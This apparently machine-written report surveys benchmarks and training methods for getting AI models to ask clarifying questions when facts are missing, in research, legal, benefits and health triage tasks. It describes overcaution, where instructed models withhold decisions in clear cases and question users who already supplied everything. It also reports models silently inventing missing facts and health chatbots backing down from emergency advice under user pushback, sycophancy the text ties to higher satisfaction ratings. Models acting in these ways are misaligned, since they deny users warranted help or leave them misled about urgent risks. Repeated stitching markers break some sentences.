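The reports' quality scores fell by 60% to 65%. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked 1.7% of the time and the other two agents never did.

Reports that stated an assumption still lost quality. In three of the four kinds of rewritten question, they lost more than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was large.

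### Too many or too few questions in long tasks

*LHAW* gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions and measured how much the tool helped. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 285 shortened tasks involving office work, coding and the use of outside software. The next table covers four of the models on the 100 software tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

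| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost as much as GPT-5.2 while asking less often. The difference in efficiency was greater on the office tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and gained 6.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% and gained 4.8. Among attempts that included a question, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its.

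But models that rarely ask aren't always efficient. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked and its success rate didn't improve, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. How often a model asks on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will ask on another.

Developers can change how often an agent asks questions by telling it how busy the user is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 when told that the user was very busy and should rarely be disturbed. It also completed fewer of the steps, 56% instead of 65%, so some of the questions it no longer asked had been useful.

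### Legal questions

Law is a good domain for these tests because a missing fact can reverse the answer and users often don't know which facts matter. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, contains 58 complete questions and 144 incomplete versions. The questions cover six areas of law and 24 American jurisdictions, and practising lawyers annotated them.

The benchmark divides the gaps into three types, called "switch", "gating" and "fatal prerequisite". Presumably a switch determines which rule applies, as the state does for the tenant's deadline, a gating fact determines whether a rule applies at all, and a fatal prerequisite is something without which the claim fails. ("Gating" here describes the missing fact, not the assistant's decision to withhold an answer.)

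Its main score, F2, combines recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of the missing facts that the model identifies. *Precision* is the share of the facts it lists as missing that really are.

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

*Thomson* (2026), which describes a similar test, gives the example of a question about a goat that injured two farmhands. The question leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the goat. Suppose one model asks only about the state. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F2 is 0.56. Another model asks about the state, the owner, the goat's name, its colour and the weather. Its precision is 0.4, but its recall is 1, so its F2 is 0.77. The more common F1 score weights precision and recall equally, so it would put the first model ahead by 0.67 to 0.57.

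F2 makes sense if missing an essential fact is much worse than asking a needless question. But it can reward a model that asks too many questions. In the goat example, a model that asks both necessary questions and eight useless ones gets the same F2 as a model that asks only about the state. Few people would answer all ten, so a developer should report precision and the number of questions alongside F2.

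*InsufficiencyBench* tested ten frontier models, and none scored above 0.46. Median recall was 0.44. A model would have scored 0.50 by finding half the missing facts and wasting half its questions. Some models hedged on everything, while others invented the missing facts and answered without saying so. No model both handled the incomplete questions properly and answered the complete ones directly.

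### Instructions to ask can overshoot

Zhang and colleagues used 432 Chinese civil judgments to test whether it helps to tell a model to ask when facts are missing. For each case, they wrote one consultation with all the important facts and another that left some out, and two legal experts checked both.

In an earlier trial, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 received incomplete consultations with no such instruction. The models flagged the information as inadequate in only 4% to 7% of cases and predicted the verdict outright in 34% to 41%. In the rest, they gave general advice, often without mentioning what was missing.

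For the main test, Zhang and colleagues told newer models to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and to ask for the missing facts otherwise. The models now caught most of the incomplete consultations, but they also asked for more from many users who had already supplied everything.

| Model | Correct on incomplete consultations | Correct on complete consultations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 61% |
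| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 62% |

Half of the consultations in this test were missing an essential fact. If real users leave one out less often, a larger share of the assistant's questions will be unnecessary. For example, if only 20 in every 100 users left one out, an assistant with Claude Opus 5's error rates would rightly question about 17 of them, but it would also question about 31 of the other 80. Nearly two-thirds of the users it questioned would already have given enough information. A developer should estimate from past conversations how often users leave out essential facts before deciding whether the error rates are acceptable.

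Noticing a gap also differs from asking a useful question about it. When Zhang and colleagues required Claude Opus 5 to ask a question, it asked at least one relevant and answerable question within two rounds in 74% of cases. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, was better than the open general-purpose models at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, but worse than most of them at writing the question.

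Asking poor questions made the verdict predictions worse than asking none. Zhang and colleagues scored how well the predictions agreed with the courts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 without asking questions, 0.56 after questions that brought out the crucial facts, and 0.39 after questions that missed them. It scored 0.65 when it had the complete consultation from the start.

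The simulated users in these conversations cooperated fully, but real clients may not. *DLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultations, found that models do worse when clients most need professional guidance. It warns that models sometimes base their advice on a client's mistaken account.

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions can overshoot in unemployment-benefit decisions too. Working with Colorado's labour department, the researchers wrote cases in which the claimant was clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or could not be judged without more facts. In one case, a worker resigns within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, when the usual local rate is $32 to $38. The worker may appear to qualify, but the adjudicator must also know whether the worker objected to the cut.

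Four leading AI platforms had access to the relevant law and official guidance, but on average they handled only 15% of the incomplete cases correctly, because they usually issued a decision instead of requesting more facts. More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to withhold a decision when information was missing, improved this result, but the systems then withheld decisions even in clear cases.

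Afane and colleagues got better results by making the model work through a checklist. Their method, SPEC, has the model extract the legal requirements from the guidance and compare each one with the facts of the case. The model decides the case only if every requirement has enough support, and otherwise names what is missing. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, the checklist gives the model a way to tell when it has enough information. SPEC was correct in 89% of cases overall.

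This supports using the professional question lists from the previous section, but the method needs good guidance. Colorado's adjudicators have a manual that lists the facts they must establish for each ground of eligibility. An assistant that handles all kinds of legal questions would first have to work out which requirements apply, and it could miss the essential fact at that stage.

### Newer models and reasoning training

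Some of these results are already old. Li and colleagues ran their experiments between June 2024 and March 2025. Huang and colleagues have since tested newer models on extended versions of the same puzzles. These models solved the original style of equation problem almost every time, even with several values missing, so Huang and colleagues had to write harder maths problems to measure differences between them. The logic problems remained difficult for the newer models.

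Su and Cardie published their study in May 2026 but tested older models, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues adapted Su and Cardie's way of classifying replies for the deep research agents, and GPT-5.4 asked questions more often than any model in the earlier study, though the tasks were very different. *LexPilot*, from October 2026, covers more recent models, but newer ones have come out since. A developer should therefore rerun the relevant test on the exact model and instructions the assistant will use.

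Newer models won't necessarily ask for missing information more often. Many have had extra training to reason at length before answering, which may make them less willing to say that they lack information. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, *AbstentionBench*, in which such training reduced models' tendency to abstain (to withhold a definite answer when they should) by 24% on average. The reduction occurred even in subjects the training had covered, and larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones.

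One plausible explanation is that reasoning training relies heavily on problems with a single answer that a program can check. If every training problem is solvable, a model gets no reward for flagging a missing number and may get some for assuming one. Long reasoning also gives it more chances to find an assumption that makes the problem solvable. Su and Cardie make a similar argument about training on human ratings: if raters prefer direct answers, training discourages the model from expressing uncertainty.

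The deep research agents fit this explanation. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which were specially trained for research tasks, outscored GPT-5.4 on most of the complete questions but hardly ever asked about the incomplete ones. They are also much smaller models, so the training may not be the cause.

Other results suggest the opposite. The reasoning model o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o on the logic puzzles in *QuestBench*, so reasoning seems to help a model work out which fact it needs once it knows that it may ask. GPT-5.2, another reasoning model, asked too often in *LHAW*. Reasoning training probably doesn't stop a model from being able to find what is missing, but it can make the model less likely to stop and ask, and developers can train that habit separately. If a model has several levels of reasoning effort, the developer should test each one, because the level that gives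 the best answers to complete questions may not be the one at which the model asks most reliably when a fact is missing.

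## Checking whether health assistants ask before they advise

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how urgently it told people to seek care. They later reported that it had recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. OpenAI objected that the researchers had judged single replies, although it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions. The details of the study partly support both sides.

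### What the ChatGPT Health study tested

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 short case descriptions. Half included measurements such as blood tests, and the other half gave only symptoms and medical history. The researchers sent each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies. In each reply, ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now.

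Their prompt ruled out a gate. It read, "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option".

The 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 replies about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the results in their supplement.

| Emergency | Information in the message | Replies that under-triaged it |
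| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms, history and measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms, history and measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history | 0 of 16 |

The researchers later added four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. One of the journal's reviewers said the combined results made the product look better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested.

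Medical Economics reported OpenAI's reply that the product isn't meant to give a single recommendation from a single prompt. That doesn't explain most of these errors, because in 18 of the 33 misses the message already included measurements. The asthma patient's message gave oxygen level, breathing rate, lung function and a raised level of carbon dioxide, so a follow-up question would have added little. In the ketoacidosis replies that the researchers quote, ChatGPT Health recognised the condition but misjudged its urgency, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

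OpenAI's objection is stronger for the mild cases, which included a sore throat and palpitations. ChatGPT Health sent patients to a doctor unnecessarily in 34% of replies when it had measurements and in 95% when it didn't. The missing facts evidently changed its advice, and it had no chance to ask for them. A user at home could have supplied a temperature or a pulse, though not a blood test.

Ramaswamy and colleagues defended their design by arguing that an assistant that fails on complete, well-organised descriptions is unlikely to do better with a real patient's incomplete account. This argument is reasonable for the emergencies with measurements, but weaker for facts that a patient could supply if asked, because the test never let the assistant ask.

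### The same cases without the forced choice

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on one version of each of the 60 cases. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. On the four emergency descriptions behind the 52% figure, how often the models under-triaged depended heavily on the format.

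| Message | Form of answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Two AI judges converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels, following instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges often scored this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss.

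That reply is a conditional answer. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice to go to hospital depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Gemini 3 Flash asked questions in 52% of its answers and Claude Opus in 17%. A doctor reviewed a small sample of 23 answers and rated 20 as safe.

Requiring a model to pick from fixed options can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment by the same group with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. A developer should therefore score an assistant in the format its users will see.

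None of this shows that the conditional answers would have worked. The ketoacidosis patient would have needed to have a meter, have the energy to use it, and read the whole reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which the model can ask questions and receive prewritten replies, which they consider the most important experiment missing from the field.

### The Oxford trial with members of the public

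Researchers at Oxford had already tested real conversations, although with older models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), they randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, then had to name a relevant condition and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home.

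| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group, most of whom used a search engine.

Part of the difference came from facts that users left out. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that about half of the mistakes seemed to result from users giving too little information or leaving out the most relevant symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones.

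The estimate of half is rough. It presumably comes from the 30 conversations that, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers inspected by hand. They found that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information too. In a press release, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, add that users often didn't know what the model needed to be told and had trouble separating its good advice from its bad. (A Google paper on seeking context, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), puts the gap down to users' difficulty in supplying context.)

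Missing facts can explain much more of the failure to name the condition than of the failure to choose the right action. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the wrong action 44% of the time, and they would presumably have been wrong about as often if they had asked users for every relevant fact and received perfect answers. Users with chatbots chose the wrong action only about 12 percentage points more often than the models did with the full scenario.

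Two participants who had the same headache scenario show what one question might have achieved. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. It suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. "Did it start suddenly?" would have brought out the missing red flag. (The stiff neck was already a reason to ask.)

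The trial can't show how much such questions would help, because the researchers didn't randomly vary whether the chatbots asked them. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. Unlike real patients, they had a written list of symptoms but couldn't feel the symptoms themselves.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the study. That figure measures only how often the models ask, so they could still fail to ask about essential details such as the onset of a headache.

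### When asking is the right next step

Benchmarks let researchers test many more cases than a trial would, and some score the decision to ask separately from the final advice. An early example, MediQ (2024), used 12,863 cases to study how a model's follow-up questions relate to its diagnoses. But diagnosis can require facts that triage doesn't, as in the headache example.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests triage by turning medical consultations into one, two or three messages from a patient and scoring the model's reply at each stage. The right reply could be to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, and people reviewed those that raised doubts.

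One example from Hua and colleagues is "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" A patient who also reports weakness on one side needs emergency care, while one who only skipped a meal and soon felt better may need just brief self-care advice. It is therefore essential to know whether the patient has other symptoms. ChatGPT-5.5 gave a long reply that began with self-care advice, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, described common causes, and only then asked its questions. Hua and colleagues object that someone who is dizzy would struggle to find the next step in that reply.

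The study covered 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and some medical models. At the 74 stages where asking was right, the models asked in only 19.0% of replies when given only the patient's words, and in 33.5% when also given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment too early, which happened in 35% of replies without the instruction and 42% with it. The instruction apparently made the models more decisive, including when they should have waited.

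Some of the other replies may also have contained questions. The scoring assigned each reply to one action, so a reply that gave advice and ended with a question could count as advice. In effect, the test measured how often models withhold advice until they get the missing facts, and it counted withholding as correct whenever the facts were insufficient. A developer who prefers conditional answers would score some of these replies higher. A length limit may also have cut off questions at the end of some replies. Hua and colleagues flagged 14.3% of the replies generated without the instruction as possibly affected.

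The models also asked at the wrong times. Without the instruction, on average only about a third of the replies scored as questions came at a stage where asking was right, compared with 72% with it. When a patient had already said enough to justify a non-urgent appointment, the models' most common mistake was to ask for more information.

A developer who looked at only one error rate could wrongly think a model safe, because a model that avoids one kind of error often makes more of another. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, the lowest rate of any model, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the cases where it should have asked a question or suggested self-care. Gemini Pro made that second error in only 15% of such cases, but it failed to recommend professional care to 64% of the patients who needed it.

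Testing only the final message would have missed many of the errors. On the publicly released half of the test cases, models given the instruction were right 74% of the time once they had all the patient's messages, compared with 58% across all stages. They got every stage right in 35% of cases.

However, each model received the patient's messages joined together, without its own earlier replies, and was given the next message whether or not it had asked for it. Because the models never had a real exchange with the patient, the test can show that a model should have asked a question, but not whether its question would have led the patient to give the right fact.

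### Stated confidence as a trigger

The triage studies offer little support for avoiding unnecessary questions by having the assistant ask only when it reports low confidence. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared replies about the same case.

The results were similar in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in every one. They reported high confidence in 96% of all rated replies, so the ratings were little help in telling good advice from bad.

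Both studies gave the chatbots fairly full descriptions, and the psychiatric messages had to contain every fact needed for the right answer. A chatbot's confidence might fall when an essential fact is missing, but a developer who wants to rely on that should check it by removing one fact at a time, as in the previous section.

### Asking about the right thing

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) gives models a way to ask for missing facts and checks what they ask for. The model reads a description of something that went wrong in a hospital and decides whether Minnesota's rules require the hospital to report it, so the task doesn't involve advising patients. A description of a fall, for example, might leave out whether the patient was seriously injured.

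The researchers broke the state's rules into the separate conditions that determine whether a hospital must report an event. This let them produce 1,362 cases with facts removed so that the hospital might or might not have to report. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of these and agreed that 29 couldn't be decided as written. At each turn, the model could either ask a question or give its decision. A second model answered the questions from the list of facts and replied "unknown" to anything not on it.

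The next table shows results for six of the 15 models. The third column gives an F1 score for how well the questions targeted the missing facts.

| Model | Asked nothing when a fact was missing | Targeting of questions (F1) | Right decision, complete cases | Right decision, missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 77% | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 78% | 96% | 90% |
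| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 77% | 98% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 66% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 25% | 58% | 44% |
| MedGemma 27B | 99.7% | Too few questions to judge | 60% | 38% |

Llama-3.1-8B generated questions roughly as often as the leading models, but mostly about the wrong things. A developer who measured only this frequency would have rated it similarly to Claude Opus 4.7.

Checking only the final decision can also miss a failure to ask. GPT-5.5 asked nothing in 16% of the cases with a missing fact but was wrong in only 8% of them, so it must have been right in at least half of the cases where it didn't ask. With so few possible decisions, a guess is often correct. A health assistant that assumes without asking that a patient isn't pregnant will also be right most of the time.

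MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, and two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical model, almost never asked for missing information. Han and colleagues suggest that medical training may reward confident answers to a single message. Medical training didn't produce consistently better results in *CARE-Bench* either, so a developer shouldn't assume that a medical model will take a history.

The leading models asked far more often here than the models in *CARE-Bench* did. One likely reason is that every turn offered asking as an explicit option. This suggests a developer could get more questions from the same model by having it choose between "ask" and "answer" before it writes anything. But the reports were synthetic, and the replies came from a cooperative source that knew all the relevant facts and would be easier to question than a frightened patient.

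Han and colleagues also wrote 257 cases in which all the facts were known but the rules were unclear, so asking a question could not help. The model should have passed these cases to a person. GPT-5.5 did so in 67% of them and GPT-5 in only 8%, even though GPT-5 asked a question in most of the cases with a missing fact.

In simulated patient consultations, models often skip standard questions. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask about the patient's past illnesses in 95% of cases, and HuatuoGPT-o1 in 62%. Models also often repeated questions that the patient had already answered. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, since past illnesses aren't essential to every request, but an old stomach ulcer can change which painkiller an assistant should recommend.

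### Using the reply

An assistant that asks the right question can still give the wrong advice. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 simulated consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reach the correct diagnosis. It attributed 30% of the errors to a failure to ask the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In another 9%, the model never produced a usable diagnosis.

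Most of the errors therefore had another cause. Some models stopped at a broad syndrome without identifying the disease. Others anchored, meaning they stuck to an early impression. Models anchored and failed to ask necessary questions much more often when the simulated patients described their symptoms vaguely or misleadingly. The two problems probably make each other worse, since a model that has settled on indigestion may not ask where the pain is.

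*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes a test that separates the two skills. It uses 4,041 cases built from emergency department records, with the information in each case divided into three parts. The model playing the nurse sees what was available on arrival, such as the main complaint and first measurements. A simulated patient is given what a patient could report, such as when the symptoms began. Neither sees what staff discovered later.

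In the first part of the test, different models question the same simulated patient. A separate model then rates the urgency of the case from what each model found out, which shows whether the questions were useful. In the second part, every model reads the same finished conversation and rates the urgency itself. Models that do well in one part don't consistently do well in the other, so a developer could use one model to ask the questions and another to judge the replies.

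The correct answer in this test is the urgency level that hospital staff recorded at the time. The Californian audit of the same scale suggests that many such ratings are too cautious, so a model that learns to match them may also be too cautious.

Some assistants draw the right conclusion from a user's reply and then abandon it. *SIM-UT* (2026) simulated users of three health chatbots: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes and lifestyle coaching in Kenya, and one that checks eligibility for a respiratory programme in India. The chatbots recognised emergencies but backed down as the conversation continued. A single-message test can't detect this. The researchers warn that backing down would even raise user satisfaction ratings, presumably because people prefer to hear that they needn't go to hospital. They fixed the problem before the revised safety system reached users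 or, for chatbots already in use, before the services expanded.

A developer can have the software record a red flag as soon as the user reports one. The assistant then shouldn't lower its recommended level of care just because the user objects to the cost or the journey. If the user instead corrects what they reported, the software could hand the case to a clinician.

A model can also notice a gap and fill it with a guess. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of users' final messages. In one case about emergency referrals, Gemini 3.5 Flash said the question seemed to have been cut off, stated what the user was probably asking, and answered that. The paper also found that the choice of AI or human judge changed how safe the models appeared, so a developer should have clinicians check a sample of the scores.

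### A scripted test for one question

The test that Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose is simple enough for a developer to run on a single question. For example, the adult from the earlier list has a headache and wants to know what to take. The tester decides that she is 30 weeks pregnant and writes that down, along with plausible replies to the other questions on the list. Her first message doesn't mention the pregnancy. If the assistant asks about it, she gives the scripted reply, and if it asks something the script doesn't cover, she says she doesn't know.

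| What the assistant does | Fault | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends ibuprofen without asking about pregnancy | It didn't ask | Make pregnancy a required field |
| Asks only where the pain is, then recommends ibuprofen | It asked about the wrong thing | Revise the question list |
| Learns that she is pregnant and still recommends ibuprofen | It didn't use the reply | Add a rule that links the reply to the advice |
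| Tells her to ring the maternity unit, then withdraws this when she says it's late | It backed down | Fix the level of care once a red flag appears |

The tester should also run a version in which she mentions the pregnancy at the start. If the assistant still recommends ibuprofen, asking better questions won't solve the problem. A second control is a user with no relevant conditions who has already answered everything on the list.

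Scripted replies are the same every time, so they make it easy to compare two versions of an assistant, but they can't show whether a real person would understand the question or bother to reply. The Oxford researchers tested with both simulated patients and real people, and the simulations didn't predict the failures they saw with people. A good score on a scripted test therefore justifies a trial with users but can't replace it.

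### AI history-taking in a clinic

Doctors learn much of what they need by asking. In a classic study that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites, doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and took their histories. Their diagnosis at that point matched the final one in 66 cases. An AI that could take a comparable history before an appointment would be useful even if it gave no advice.

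Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a Google study published in The Lancet. In the study, 98 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston talked to Google's chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses and sometimes suggested next steps to discuss with the doctor. Doctors watched every conversation live, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of the cases.

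Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six. Having no stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a month would need to stop about 300 of them.

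The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better than they would have with a paper questionnaire or no interview. It took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. Agreement with the final diagnosis is also an imperfect measure of how good the chatbot's questions were, since a chatbot can miss an important fact and still list the right disease.

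The chatbot's omissions were unusually easy to correct in this setting because every patient had an appointment within days. If the chatbot didn't ask about a medicine, the doctor could ask at the visit. A parent who asks an assistant at night how much ibuprofen to give a child will probably act on the answer straight away, so the results from Boston are weak evidence of how safe the same chatbot would be at home.

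## Training a model to ask only when it needs to

Models often answer a question even when they can detect, if prompted, that a fact is missing. Developers can try to change this with a prompt or further training, but a model that learns to ask more may also question people who have already given it all the information it needs. Training therefore has to teach the model what to ask and when to answer without asking.

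### Why raters favour full answers

Companies usually finish training an assistant with human ratings. A rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies, and the company trains the model to write more replies like the highest-ranked ones.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that having raters compare single replies works against questions. A rater who compares "5 mL" with "What strength is printed on the bottle?" sees a complete answer beside an incomplete one, and never sees the better answer the question would have led to. They present this as speculation and didn't examine any company's ratings.

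To fix this, Zhang and colleagues have the rater answer the model's question and read its next reply before deciding which first reply was better. In their experiments, they simulated the raters, using real Google searches that different people had answered differently. A direct answer's score was the share of simulated users who wanted that answer, and a question's score was the share who got the answer they wanted after replying. In a tie, the direct answer won. Three small models trained this way matched users' expected answers 4% to 5% better than models trained on ratings of a single reply.

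The method accounts for the user's time only through the tie rule. In the Rochester example, nine in ten users mean the city in New York. A clarifying question could satisfy the tenth user as well, so the method would choose to ask, although OpenAI's Model Spec rejects asking in this case.

### What a prompt can do

The easiest method is to tell the model to ask when something is missing. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) compared several prompts with their own training method, CIGAsk. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts. About 16% of the questions lack information needed to answer them, such as the year.

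| Method | Asked when a fact was missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Quality of answers (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt to choose between asking and answering | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Training on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked more often about complete questions than about incomplete ones. Its questions could also be too vague to help. In one case, the accounts listed a tax figure for both 2018 and 2019, and the user hadn't said which year. The prompted model asked for "more context", the simulated user repeated the original request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and got the right one. (The simulated user had instructions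 to resist vague questions. A real person might have volunteered the year.)

Prompting a model to ask questions can make its answers worse. In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed facts from medical exam questions and let models ask for them. On one exam, Llama-3.1-8B got 48% right when it answered directly and 40% when a prompt encouraged it to ask first.

These are small models, and larger ones follow such instructions better. In the legal consultations described earlier, an instruction to ask was enough for Claude Opus 5 to catch most incomplete cases, but it also questioned many users needlessly. A developer with access to a leading model should therefore try a prompt and a question list before paying for training.

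### Rewarding questions that help

Most of the newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, a pointless question before a right answer gets the same score as a useful one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score the question itself.

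CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply helps a model reach the correct answer. A copy of the model that stays fixed during this stage of training calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the whole conversation and once with the user's reply blanked out.

gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward. The next table applies this calculation to the example of the parent with the ibuprofen, using invented probabilities.

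| What the parent has, and the reply | Correct answer | Probability without the reply | Probability with it | Gain | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infant drops, and says so | 2.5 mL | 10% | 60% | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| Children's liquid, and says so | 5 mL | 80% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Infant drops, but the question was vague and the reply is "She has a fever" | 2.5 mL | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
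| Infant drops, but misreads the label | 2.5 mL | 10% | 4% | −0.92, raised to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The model gets a large reward for asking about the bottle in the first row and a small one for the same question in the second, where it would probably have been right without asking. In the last row, the model loses reward for a good question because the parent made a mistake.

The reward also doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. The model is penalized no more for recommending a double dose than for misquoting a figure from a company's accounts. A developer training a dosing assistant would need to account for harm separately, for instance by penalizing dangerous mistakes more heavily.

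Freezing the copy matters because the model would otherwise score its own questions with a measure that changes as it learns. When Li and colleagues used the current model instead, it asked about only 23% of the incomplete questions, and the quality of its answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

CIGAsk gives each reply credit for the improvement it brings when it arrives. This misallocates credit when facts matter only in combination. For example, if a medicine is dangerous only for patients who are both dehydrated and taking a certain other drug, whichever of the two questions is asked second would earn all the credit.

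ProMed divides the credit using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The program adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each one improves the prediction. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution across all the orders. Suppose that knowing both facts about the patient raises the log-probability of the right advice by 1.2, but knowing only one doesn't raise it at all. Whichever of the two comes second contributes 1.2, so each averages 0.6. The medicine's flavour contributes nothing in any order, so its value is 0.

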